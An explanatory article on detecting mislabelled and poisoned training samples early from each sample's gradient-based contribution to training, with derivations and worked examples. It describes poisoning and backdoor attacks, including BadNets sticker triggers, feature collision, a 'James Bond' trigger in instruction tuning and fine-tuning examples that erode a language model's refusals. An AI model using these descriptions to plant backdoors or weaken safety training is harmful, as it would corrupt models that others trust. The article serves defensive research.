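# Detecting harmful or poisoned training data early from each sample's contribution to training

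## Harmful training data and the idea of catching it early

Large training sets usually contain some examples that damage any machine-learning model trained on them. Early detection of harmful training data tries to find those examples during training, so that a developer can remove them before the run ends. Detection relies on what each example does to the model, or on how quickly the model fits it. The damage need not come from an attacker. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace anomalous examples to natural causes such as measurement error, to labelling mistakes by people or software, and to adversaries who plant them.

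### How a model trains, and why it can converge on bad data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. For an image classifier, a training sample might be a photograph with the label "dog". The loss measures how badly the model's output fits that label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. A setting called the learning rate controls how far. Training software processes samples in small groups called batches. It averages the gradients in a batch, takes one step, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. From time to time, the software also saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, that developers can return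 to.

A model has converged when further training hardly changes its training loss. It then fits its training data, which is desirable only if the data are good. Developers therefore keep a set of trusted samples, called the validation set, out of training and measure the model on it.

Training can converge even when the resulting network does no better than guessing on new images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a random one, then trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception architecture reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% on the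 test images. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When they randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and the test error rose with the share of corrupted labels. Theorists still study the contrast between random and true labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why a perfect fit does so little harm when the labels are right.

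A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the data is clean. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a security guide for developers of language models, recommends monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning. But in the random-label experiments, the loss on CIFAR-10 still went to zero, although convergence took longer as the share of bad labels grew. Early detectors look for this kind of effect in individual samples.

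### Kinds of harmful sample

Harmful samples differ in their target, and so in where the damage appears. The simplest kind, a sample mislabelled by accident or by design, has no particular target. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bird photograph labelled "dog". To fit such a sample, a network has to learn details that apply only to that image, which worsens its performance on new images. Label errors occur even in reference datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong.

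In data poisoning, someone deliberately inserts or alters training samples to change the model. Untargeted poisoning, also called an availability or indiscriminate attack, aims to lower the model's overall performance. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of an attack on spam filters. The attacker sends spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trains on it starts to block legitimate mail. Flipping labels at random can have a similar effect, though NIST notes that it may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. A subtler variety is the unlearnable example, a sample with an almost invisible alteration that makes a model trained on it perform badly on clean data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists unlearnable examples among the protections for data, because owners can alter their own images so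 that unauthorised training on them fails. The developer faces the same detection problem whether the alteration is meant as an attack or as protection.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on particular inputs and leaves the rest intact. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to mistake one specific photograph of a dog for a fish. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique called feature collision, in which the attacker slightly alters some training images of fish until the network represents them internally much as it represents that dog. A person who checks the altered images sees fish correctly labeled "fish", but the trained model classifies the dog as a fish.

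In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger rather than a particular input, and the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs whenever they had a special sticker on them. To create this kind of backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. The resulting model can perform as well as the best clean ones on ordinary images, so the usual tests don't detect the backdoor. Even after the street sign network was retrained for another task, its accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger appeared.

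The last kind concerns language models. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset to suit it to a task. An openly harmful fine-tuning example might pair a request for help committing a crime with an answer that provides it. Wang and Luan report research in which a handful of carefully crafted examples drastically weakened a model's tendency to refuse such requests. They also report that outliers with no toxic content can erode safety to a comparable degree.

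### Two families of early signal

A contribution score estimates how much a training sample's updates lowered the validation loss. A positive score means that the sample helped, and a negative score means that it did harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a training step on one sample lowers the loss on a test sample when the two samples' gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it when they oppose each other. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turns this principle into a method, TracIn, which tracks the loss on a test sample and attributes each change to the training samples in use at that moment. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes related scores during training.

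Scores of this kind need a validation set, and to compute them during a run, a developer must have that set before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) counts this as a key limitation of the approach. The choice of validation set also determines what counts as harm. A set of ordinary street signs contains no stickers, so a sample that plants the sticker backdoor may not raise the loss on it. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) therefore measures influence on a small set of known unsafe outputs, which might come from user reports. A sample is then suspect if it "helps", meaning that it makes those outputs more likely.

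A learning-speed signal records how fast the model fits each sample. Suppose an image of a bird is mislabelled "dog". Training on that image pushes the network towards "dog", but the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird", so for most of training its score for "dog" on that image stays well below its score for "bird". Pleiss and colleagues measure the gap between the score for the assigned label and the highest other score, and average it over the epochs. They stop training before the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run, because a network that trains to convergence memorises the wrong labels.

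This requires only a log of the model's outputs or losses, and no trusted data, but the signal does not measure how a sample affects other samples. For example, a photograph of an uncommon dog breed is useful, but it is also hard to learn. A network may also learn a deliberately harmful sample quickly, because an attacker can choose a pattern that is easy to learn.

Content filters instead examine the text or image itself, usually before training, and ignore its effect on the model. They are better suited to openly harmful material than to poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the harder case by mixing 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset, then applying several filters that look for unusual text, along with a language model as judge of quality. Because the poisoned examples read like normal exercises,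 most configurations found none of them, and the best still missed the majority.

When samples are scored matters as well as how. A developer can compute scores during a run or from checkpoints saved in its first part, and both approaches use an early window, a stretch of training well before convergence. Post-hoc attribution scores the samples after training has ended. Some post-hoc methods use only the final model, while others retrain the model on different subsets of the data to see what changes. TracIn can be used early or post hoc, depending on whether it is given early checkpoints, which can provide a warning, or checkpoints from the whole run, which provide an explanation afterwards.

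Measuring a sample's influence early in training may not be enough. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, found that a sample's early influence correlated only weakly with its later influence, and they detected corrupted samples more accurately from the convergence period than from the full run. Wang and colleagues saw a related shift in language-model training, where general text contributed most at first and text close to the target task contributed most later. A sample that scores low early in a run may therefore contribute more later.

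### What early detection would save

The case for trying anyway is that early detection could save computing resources. Untargeted poisoning usually shows in a model's accuracy, but NIST remarks that discovering it at the testing or deployment stage may be less desirable. Zhao and colleagues point out that with flipped labels, the computing resources are already used up by the time the victim notices abnormal test errors, so the attack has worked as a denial of service. The developer then has to clean the data and train again. A reliable early warning would save the rest of the spoiled run and, if the developer can drop the flagged samples and continue, the second run too. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) observes that uninformative and harmful data waste computation in general, even without an attacker. Ordinary tests may never expose a backdoor, so if it isn't detected early,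 it may not be detected at all.

Stopping training early is a cruder remedy than detecting poisoned samples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that tied the phrase "James Bond" to wrong answers in a sentiment task. The attack was 21.4% effective after two epochs and 92.8% effective after ten, so stopping at two would have avoided most of the damage. But validation accuracy was 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten, and the developer would still not have known which samples were poisoned. Detection aims to remove those samples without losing that accuracy.

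### How to judge a detector

A detector flags some samples and passes the rest. In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 samples, 500 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also known as recall or true positive rate, is the share of harmful samples that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 200 of 9,500, or 2.1%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are harmful, here 400 of 600, or 67%. Even with a low false positive rate, then, a third of the flagged samples are clean, and with the same detection and false positive rates, that share grows as harmful samples become rarer. Some papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which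 is 0.73 here. The best content filter in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reached an F1 score of 0.378.

All these figures depend on the developer's threshold for flagging a sample. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, using a curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

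Detection rate and AUC can be calculated only if someone knows which samples are harmful, so in most experiments researchers plant the harmful samples themselves. In real datasets they can usually measure only precision. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag 5,440 images in the ImageNet validation set and asked crowd workers to check each one. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors, a precision of 54%. On the CIFAR-10 test set they confirmed 54 of 275, or 20%. Nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

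## How one training step is divided among its samples

A contribution score divides the effect of a training step among the samples in its batch. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, deriving this division takes a few lines of algebra. Most large models are trained with Adam, a more complicated method that needs a different formula.

### The share of a single sample

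Let $w_t$ be the model's parameters before step $t$, written as one long list of numbers. Let $\ell(w, z)$ be the loss on sample $z$ when the parameters are $w$, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of that loss at $w_t$. For a batch $B$ and a learning rate $\eta$, an SGD step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{z \in B} g_z$$

Averaging the gradients instead of adding them has the same effect as dividing $\eta$ by the batch size.

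Now take a validation sample $v$, whose gradient at the same parameters is $g_v$. Over a very small move, the loss on $v$ changes almost in a straight line. The change is then roughly the dot product of $g_v$ with the move. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Mathematicians call this a first-order approximation, because it ignores terms that depend on the square or higher powers of the move. The fall in validation loss becomes

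$$\ell(w_t, v) - \ell(w_{t+1}, v) \;\approx\; g_v \cdot (w_t - w_{t+1}) \;=\; \sum_{z \in B} \eta \, g_v \cdot g_z$$

The right-hand side has one term for each sample, so the share of sample $z$ is $\eta \, g_v \cdot g_z$, the learning rate times the dot product of the sample's gradient with the validation gradient. To score $z$ against a whole validation set, a developer sums its shares over the validation samples.

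Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, the validation gradient is (1, 0), and the batch has three samples.

| Sample | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| b | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| c | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.9 | −0.09 |

The step lowers the validation loss by about 0.04. Without c, the loss would fall by 0.13, so c cancels more than two thirds of the reduction from a and b.

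Garima and colleagues derived this formula from an exact definition of influence. A training sample's influence on a test sample is the total fall in the test sample's loss over all the steps that used the training sample. If every step uses a single sample, these influences add up exactly to the fall in the test sample's loss over the whole of training. But in practice steps use batches, and they saw no obvious way to split the actual loss change among a batch's members. The first-order approximation can be split because it is a sum over samples. To check the approximation, they trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual loss changes at individual steps for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978.

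Adding up these products at every step requires the parameters at every step, which developers don't normally keep. TracIn's practical version uses a few saved checkpoints instead. It computes the same product at each checkpoint and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(z, v) = \eta_1 \, g_v^{(1)} \cdot g_z^{(1)} + \eta_2 \, g_v^{(2)} \cdot g_z^{(2)} + \dots$$

The number in brackets shows which checkpoint the gradients come from, and $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and so on are the learning rates in use around those checkpoints. The formula assumes that training visits each sample once between checkpoints. It can also be read as an estimate of the effect a sample would have had if the run had used it at each checkpoint, so it can score samples that were never in the training set. Garima and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, rather than from the very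 beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are too small to add much. An early detector that follows this advice should therefore skip the start of a run.

### Why the shares are Shapley values

Other ways of splitting the loss change could also add up to the right total. Wang and colleagues showed that this one agrees with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a group's profit among its members. Imagine that the samples of a batch join the step one at a time, in random order. When $z$ joins, the fall in validation loss changes by some amount, and the Shapley value of $z$ is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For a batch of $n$ samples, the formula is

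$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq B \setminus \{z\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \big( U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \big)$$

where $U(S)$ is the fall in validation loss if the step uses only the samples in $S$. The inner sum runs over every group of $k-1$ other samples. The binomial coefficient is the number of such groups, so dividing by it gives an average for each group size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the sizes. (Wang and colleagues define $U$ as the loss after the step minus the loss before it, so their printed formulas have the opposite sign.)

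The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. A sample that never changes the outcome gets zero, and two samples with the same effect on every group get the same score. The scores in a batch add up to the batch's total effect. If the quantity to be shared is a sum, a sample's score is the sum of its scores for the parts. Because of this last property, a developer can score each step separately and add the results over the whole run.

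Earlier researchers applied the Shapley value to data by training a new model on each of many subsets, which is impossible for large models because the number of subsets doubles with every added sample. In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang and colleagues, applies it to a single training step. Under the first-order approximation, adding $z$ to any group of samples changes the fall in loss by the same amount, $\eta \, g_v \cdot g_z$, so the Shapley value of $z$, which is an average over all groups, equals that amount. This is also TracIn's score for $z$ at that step.

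The result justifies how the method divides credit, but it does not make a low score stronger evidence of harm. At each step, the method starts from the parameters the run actually reached and works out what effect a smaller batch would have had from there. It then adds up these effects across steps. It does not work out how the run would have gone without the sample.

### How samples in a batch affect each other's scores

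The straight-line approximation ignores curvature. As the parameters move, the validation gradient itself changes, and the Hessian matrix $H$ of second derivatives records how. Writing $G_S$ for the sum of the gradients in a group $S$, the second-order approximation is

$$U(S) \approx \eta \, g_v \cdot G_S - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \, G_S^{\top} H \, G_S$$

The last term multiplies the gradients of different samples together, so the effect of one sample now depends on which others are present. Wang and colleagues proved that the Shapley value still has a simple form:

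$$\phi_z \approx \eta \, g_v \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \, g_z^{\top} H \, G_B$$

In the example, suppose $H$ is twice the identity matrix, so the validation loss curves upwards equally in both directions. The three gradients add up to (0.4, −0.1). The correction for sample a is 0.005 × 2 × (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0030, which lowers its score from 0.08 to 0.0770. Sample b falls from 0.05 to 0.0476, while sample c rises from −0.09 to −0.0863. The scores now add up to 0.0383.

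With only three samples, it is easy to check the score of a against the definition.

| Samples already in the step | Fall in loss without a | Fall in loss with a | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0732 | 0.0732 |
| b | 0.0459 | 0.1127 | 0.0668 |
| c | −0.0982 | −0.0110 | 0.0872 |
| b and c | −0.0425 | 0.0383 | 0.0808 |

The average difference is 0.0732 for the empty group, 0.0770 for the two groups of one and 0.0808 for the group of two. Their mean is 0.0770, which matches the formula. Sample a adds least when b is present, because b has already moved the parameters in a similar direction, and most when c is present, because a offsets c's effect.

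Wang and colleagues point out that this term spreads credit among similar samples. If the batch contained a second copy of a, each copy would score 0.0702, whereas the first-order score would stay at 0.08. Copies of a harmful sample can instead worsen each other's scores. With a second copy of c, each copy would score −0.0945, compared with −0.0863 for c alone, because the loss rises more steeply as the two copies push it up.

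These corrections are small, including in a real model. Wang and colleagues tested both approximations on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They drew random subsets from a batch and compared the predicted loss change with the actual one. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first-order approximation was generally off by less than 5% and the second-order one by less than 2%. At 0.0001, the limits were 10% and 4%. The relative error grew because the actual loss change was so much smaller. First-order scores should therefore be accurate enough to rank most samples, provided that the model is trained with SGD.

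### How the ghost dot product finds every score at once

Training software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the loss, one layer at a time. Normally it produces only the total gradient of the batch. A developer could get a separate gradient for each sample by running backpropagation on one sample at a time, but for a batch of 16 that would be at least 16 times slower. Storing all 16 gradients would also take a lot of memory, since each one is as large as the model.

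The "ghost" dot product of Wang and colleagues avoids both problems. It adapts a technique from privacy research, and relies on the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies a list of inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights to produce a list of outputs. During backpropagation, the software calculates how the loss would change with each output. Call that list $d$. The gradient for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is simply $x_i d_j$. So two short lists determine the whole table of gradients. For two samples, the dot product of their tables is

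$$(x_1 \cdot x_2)(d_1 \cdot d_2)$$

For example, let one sample have $x_1 = (1, 2)$ and $d_1 = (3, -1)$, and let the other have $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_2 = (2, 1)$. The full gradient tables have the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) for the first sample, and (0, 0) and (2, 1) for the second. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results gives 12 − 2 = 10. Multiplying the dot products $x_1 \cdot x_2 = 2$ and $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 5$ also gives 10, without writing out either table. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this shortcut uses 2,000 numbers per sample instead of a million gradients.

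One training step then goes as follows:

1. The software adds the validation sample to the training batch and runs the network on all of them.
2. It runs backpropagation once on the sum of their losses. Because no sample's loss depends on another sample's outputs, each sample still has its own list $d$ in every layer.
3. In each layer, it takes the dot product of every training sample's $x$ with the validation sample's $x$, does the same for $d$, and multiplies the two results.
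4. For each training sample, it adds these products over all layers and multiplies by the learning rate. This is the first-order score.
5. It builds the parameter update from the stored lists of the training samples alone, so that the model never trains on the validation sample.

A text sample has a list $x$ and a list $d$ for every position in the text, so the software has to combine all pairs of positions. For long texts and small layers, forming the gradient tables instead can take less computation. The second-order score needs one more backpropagation. The product of the Hessian and the batch's total gradient is the same for every sample, so the software computes it only once.

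For SGD, the ghost method adds no error of its own, and it covers every layer it supports at every step. By contrast, Garima and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with the checkpoint version of TracIn used only the network's last layer and one checkpoint in every 30. Wang and colleagues warn that such scores depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints and that using the last layer alone may bias them.

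### Why Adam needs a different formula

The derivation so far depends on the step being a plain sum of gradients. Under Adam it is not. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). With $G_t$ for the batch gradient, and with every operation applied to each parameter separately, the rule is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) G_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) G_t^2$$

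$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

This breaks the derivation in two places. The average $m$ contains gradients from earlier batches, so part of each move comes from samples that are not in the current batch. The current gradients also appear in the denominator, so their effects no longer add up. This second problem is clearest at the first step of a run, when Adam's correction of both averages makes every parameter move by almost exactly the learning rate, and only the sign of its gradient matters. In the example, the batch gradient is (0.4, −0.1). Without sample c it would be (1.3, −0.2), which has the same signs, so removing c would not change the step, although its score under SGD is −0.09.

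Wang and colleagues knew of the problem. They trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and used the SGD formula as a stand-in. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* proposes a repair. It treats the averages from previous steps as fixed, and replaces the awkward denominator with a straight-line approximation around its previous value. It then drops every term that contains the sample's gradient more than once. With the sign converted, this leaves

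$$\phi_z \approx \eta \, g_v \cdot \frac{C_1 m_{t-1}}{A_t} + \eta \, g_v \cdot \frac{C_2 \, g_z}{A_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the denominator from the previous step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that approach $\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_1$ as training goes on. The first term comes from the history of the run. The second comes from the sample and is proportional to $g_z$, so the ghost technique can be used again.

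Dividing by $A_t$ can change the sign of a sample's own term. Suppose the validation gradient were (1, 1). Under SGD, sample b would have a slightly positive score, because 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If $A_t$ were (1, 0.1), the sum would be 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, making the sample's own term negative.

As printed, the paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.1, gives the score of $z$ as the dot product of the validation gradient with the whole Adam update, $m_t / (\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)$. Every sample in a batch would then get the same score, and the scores in a batch of 16 would add up to 16 times the actual loss change. The printed proof has the same problem, since it equates the marginal contribution of $z$ with the entire update. The appendix treats the current gradient as that of $z$ alone, and the two-term formula above follows from that reading.

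In the two-term formula, the history term is identical for every sample in a batch, and with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ its weight is nine times that of the sample's own gradient. It doesn't affect the ranking within a batch, but it can push a harmful sample's score above zero when the run as a whole is going well. A detector that flags negative scores should therefore use only the term for the sample's own gradient.

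How much does the choice of formula matter? The paper gives several correlations, which refer to different comparisons.

| What the paper compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from retraining on subsets: SGD against Adam | 0.058 |
| SGD-based scores against true contributions under Adam, according to the abstract and conclusion | 0.11 |
| SGD-based scores against true contributions, according to the list of contributions in the introduction | 0.74 |
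| SGD-based scores against measured one-step effects within a single Adam run | 0.84 |
| Adam-based scores against the same measured effects | 0.999 |

Unlike the others, the first figure shows whether a sample has the same value under two optimizers, by comparing a set of models trained with each. Apparently it does not. But some of the disagreement may be noise, since Wang and colleagues note that values from retraining are noisy, and the paper reports no comparison between two sets of models trained with the same optimizer.

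The paper does not clearly tie 0.11 or 0.74 to a particular experiment. The 0.11 probably belongs to a plot of SGD-based scores against Adam-based ones, which the text describes as coming from separate training runs. The 0.74 describes the same kind of comparison as the 0.84 in the experimental section, but the numbers differ. The 0.84 is the most relevant for a developer who wants to score samples during an Adam run. It suggests that the SGD formula gives a rough guide to a sample's immediate effect, and that the Adam formula is much better.

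The ghost version of the Adam formula is least accurate at the start of training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact calculation overall, but only 0.75 in a test on the first ten steps, when Adam's steps are relatively large and the straight-line approximation is worst.

Evidence is mixed on how well the SGD formula works in practice. Wang and colleagues paraphrased a training text and used the paraphrase as the validation sample. Their SGD-based scores ranked the original text first among about 320,000, even though the model was trained with AdamW. In a similar test in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, the original had an average rank of 150 among about 1,000 texts with SGD-based scores and 6.6 with Adam-based ones. The two tests used different models and datasets, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

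*OptiSelect* (2026) describes two other methods that also correct for Adam. LESS extends TracIn with Adam's average of squared gradients, and TrackStar divides each sample's gradient by the square root of that average. The developers of TrackStar reported that uncorrected scores favoured long examples with large gradients over the ones that influenced the model.

### Influence functions ask about a finished model

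Influence functions are an older approach, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics to modern machine learning. They estimate how the finished model would differ if one sample had been missing from the training set. Let $\hat{w}$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training samples. Koh and Liang give a little extra weight to sample $z$, work out how the minimum shifts, and treat removal as a small negative weight of $-1/n$. Removing $z$ then changes the loss on $v$ by approximately the following amount, where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss:

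$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla \ell(\hat{w}, v)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\hat{w}, z)$$

A positive value means that the loss would rise without the sample, so the sample helped. The formula multiplies the same kinds of gradient as a contribution score, but puts the inverse of a Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training loss, between them. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because moving the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on the other samples.

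The derivation assumes that the parameters minimize a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). When these conditions hold, the estimate can be very good. Koh and Liang tested it on a linear classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retraining. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

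An early checkpoint is not at a minimum of the training loss. The loss may curve downwards in some directions there, in which case the classical influence formula no longer describes a shift of the minimum. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that even at the end of training, large networks typically stop at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary, where the formula is undefined. Inverting the Hessian directly also takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, although Koh and Liang found a way to approximate the result without writing out the Hessian.

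In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no downward curvature, and add a small constant so that the inverse exists. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the modified formula estimates how the current parameters, converged or not, would shift if one sample counted for less, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters or outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models. A developer could therefore apply the formula to an early checkpoint, but it would estimate only small changes around that checkpoint and would not predict what the finished model would be like without the sample.

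Influence functions and TracIn also treat duplicates differently. Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one of two identical training samples is likely to have no effect, even when the pair has a strong influence. An influence function can therefore miss both. TracIn scores each copy by its effect when it was used in training, which is an advantage if an attacker has planted many similar samples.

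### What a negative early score proves

A negative score means that a sample made this validation loss higher than it would have been without that sample, at this step and starting from these parameters. This holds only if the approximation is good and the formula matches the optimizer.

The score doesn't indicate why a sample is harmful. A poisoned image, an accidental error, and a correct sample of something the validation set doesn't cover can all produce the same gradient. When Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text for validation, the scores of ordinary, unaltered web pages soon turned negative.

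The one-step score also doesn't show whether the harm will last, because later steps may undo it. Following a sample's effect to the end of training requires tracking how the small shift it caused in the parameters changes at every later step. Under SGD, each step multiplies that shift by $I - \eta H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss on that step's batch. Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and the curvature is 2 in every direction. Each step then shrinks the shift to 80% of its size, and after 20 steps about 1% of it remains. In a flat direction the shift would stay the same size, and where the loss curves downwards it would grow.

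Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested how well scores that follow a sample's effect to the end of training predict that effect. They trained models with AdamW, repeated each run with one sample left out of one step, and compared the final validation losses. They tested a version of the score derived for SGD and a new one derived for AdamW. The table shows how well each version's ranking of the samples agreed with the ranking from the repeated runs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

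| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD version | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

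The AdamW version did better in every case, but both versions became less reliable as the learning rate rose. In the MNIST experiments, the error also depended on how much training was still to come, because each later step adds a small error of its own. This is a disadvantage for early detection, since a sample's first appearances have the most training after them.

Short-range scores can still be useful for selecting training data. In Deng and colleagues' tests, scores that looked only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as scores that followed a sample's effect to the end of the run.

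## Experiments with mislabelled samples

Mislabelled samples are the easiest kind of harmful data to study, because researchers can create any number of them by changing labels. Most detectors rely on the finding that networks tend to fit correctly labelled samples first and memorise wrong labels later. The two groups should therefore differ most before memorisation begins.

### Why networks learn correct labels first

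Suppose a ten-class training set contains 1,000 photographs of birds, and 400 of them have wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine classes. The 600 correct labels push the network to link the features that birds share with "bird", while only about 44 labels push it towards each of the other classes. The network therefore soon predicts "bird" for nearly all 1,000 photographs. From then on, the correctly labelled photographs have a low loss and small gradients, so the 400 wrong labels account for more and more of each update. The network can fit these labels only by learning details of individual images, which researchers call memorisation.

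Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments hinted at this order, since convergence took longer as the share of wrong labels grew. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) credits the finding itself to experiments by Arpit and colleagues in 2017 and Toneva and colleagues in 2018.

Pleiss and colleagues turned it into a score in 2020, the area under the margin. Let $z_k^{(t)}$ be the network's output for class $k$ at epoch $t$, before the software converts the outputs into probabilities, and let $y$ be the assigned label. Over $T$ epochs, the score is

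$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose a bird labelled "dog" has margins of −3, −4, −2 and 1 over four epochs, and a correctly labelled bird has margins of 1, 3, 4 and 5. Their scores, which are the average margins, are −2 and 3.25. By the fourth epoch the network fits both labels, so the sign of the margin no longer separates the two samples, but the average still does. Pleiss and colleagues stop before the first drop in the learning rate, so their score uses only early epochs.

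Such scores work better on some kinds of label error, or label noise, than on others. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability, as in the bird example. Asymmetric noise changes it to a similar class. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the image, so ambiguous images are more likely to be mislabelled.

### How much of the run a detector needs

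Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, proposed a score computed over the whole training run, and also tested it on only part of the run. After every epoch, they record the entropy of the model's prediction for each training image. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class. They count the entropy as positive if the most probable class matches the label, and as negative otherwise. The sum over all epochs is the signed entropy integral, and a strongly negative sum suggests a wrong label.

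For example, a prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% for three classes has an entropy of 0.80. It adds 0.80 to an image's score if the image is labelled as the first class and subtracts 0.80 if it is labelled as either of the other two. A prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% adds or subtracts only 0.11, so the score depends mostly on the epochs in which the model's predictions are still uncertain.

Li and colleagues set a threshold by deliberately mislabelling some of the training images. They move a random selection into an invented class, such as "other lesions", and use the average score of those images as the cutoff. For a dataset of skin photographs with seven classes, they relabel one eighth of the images.

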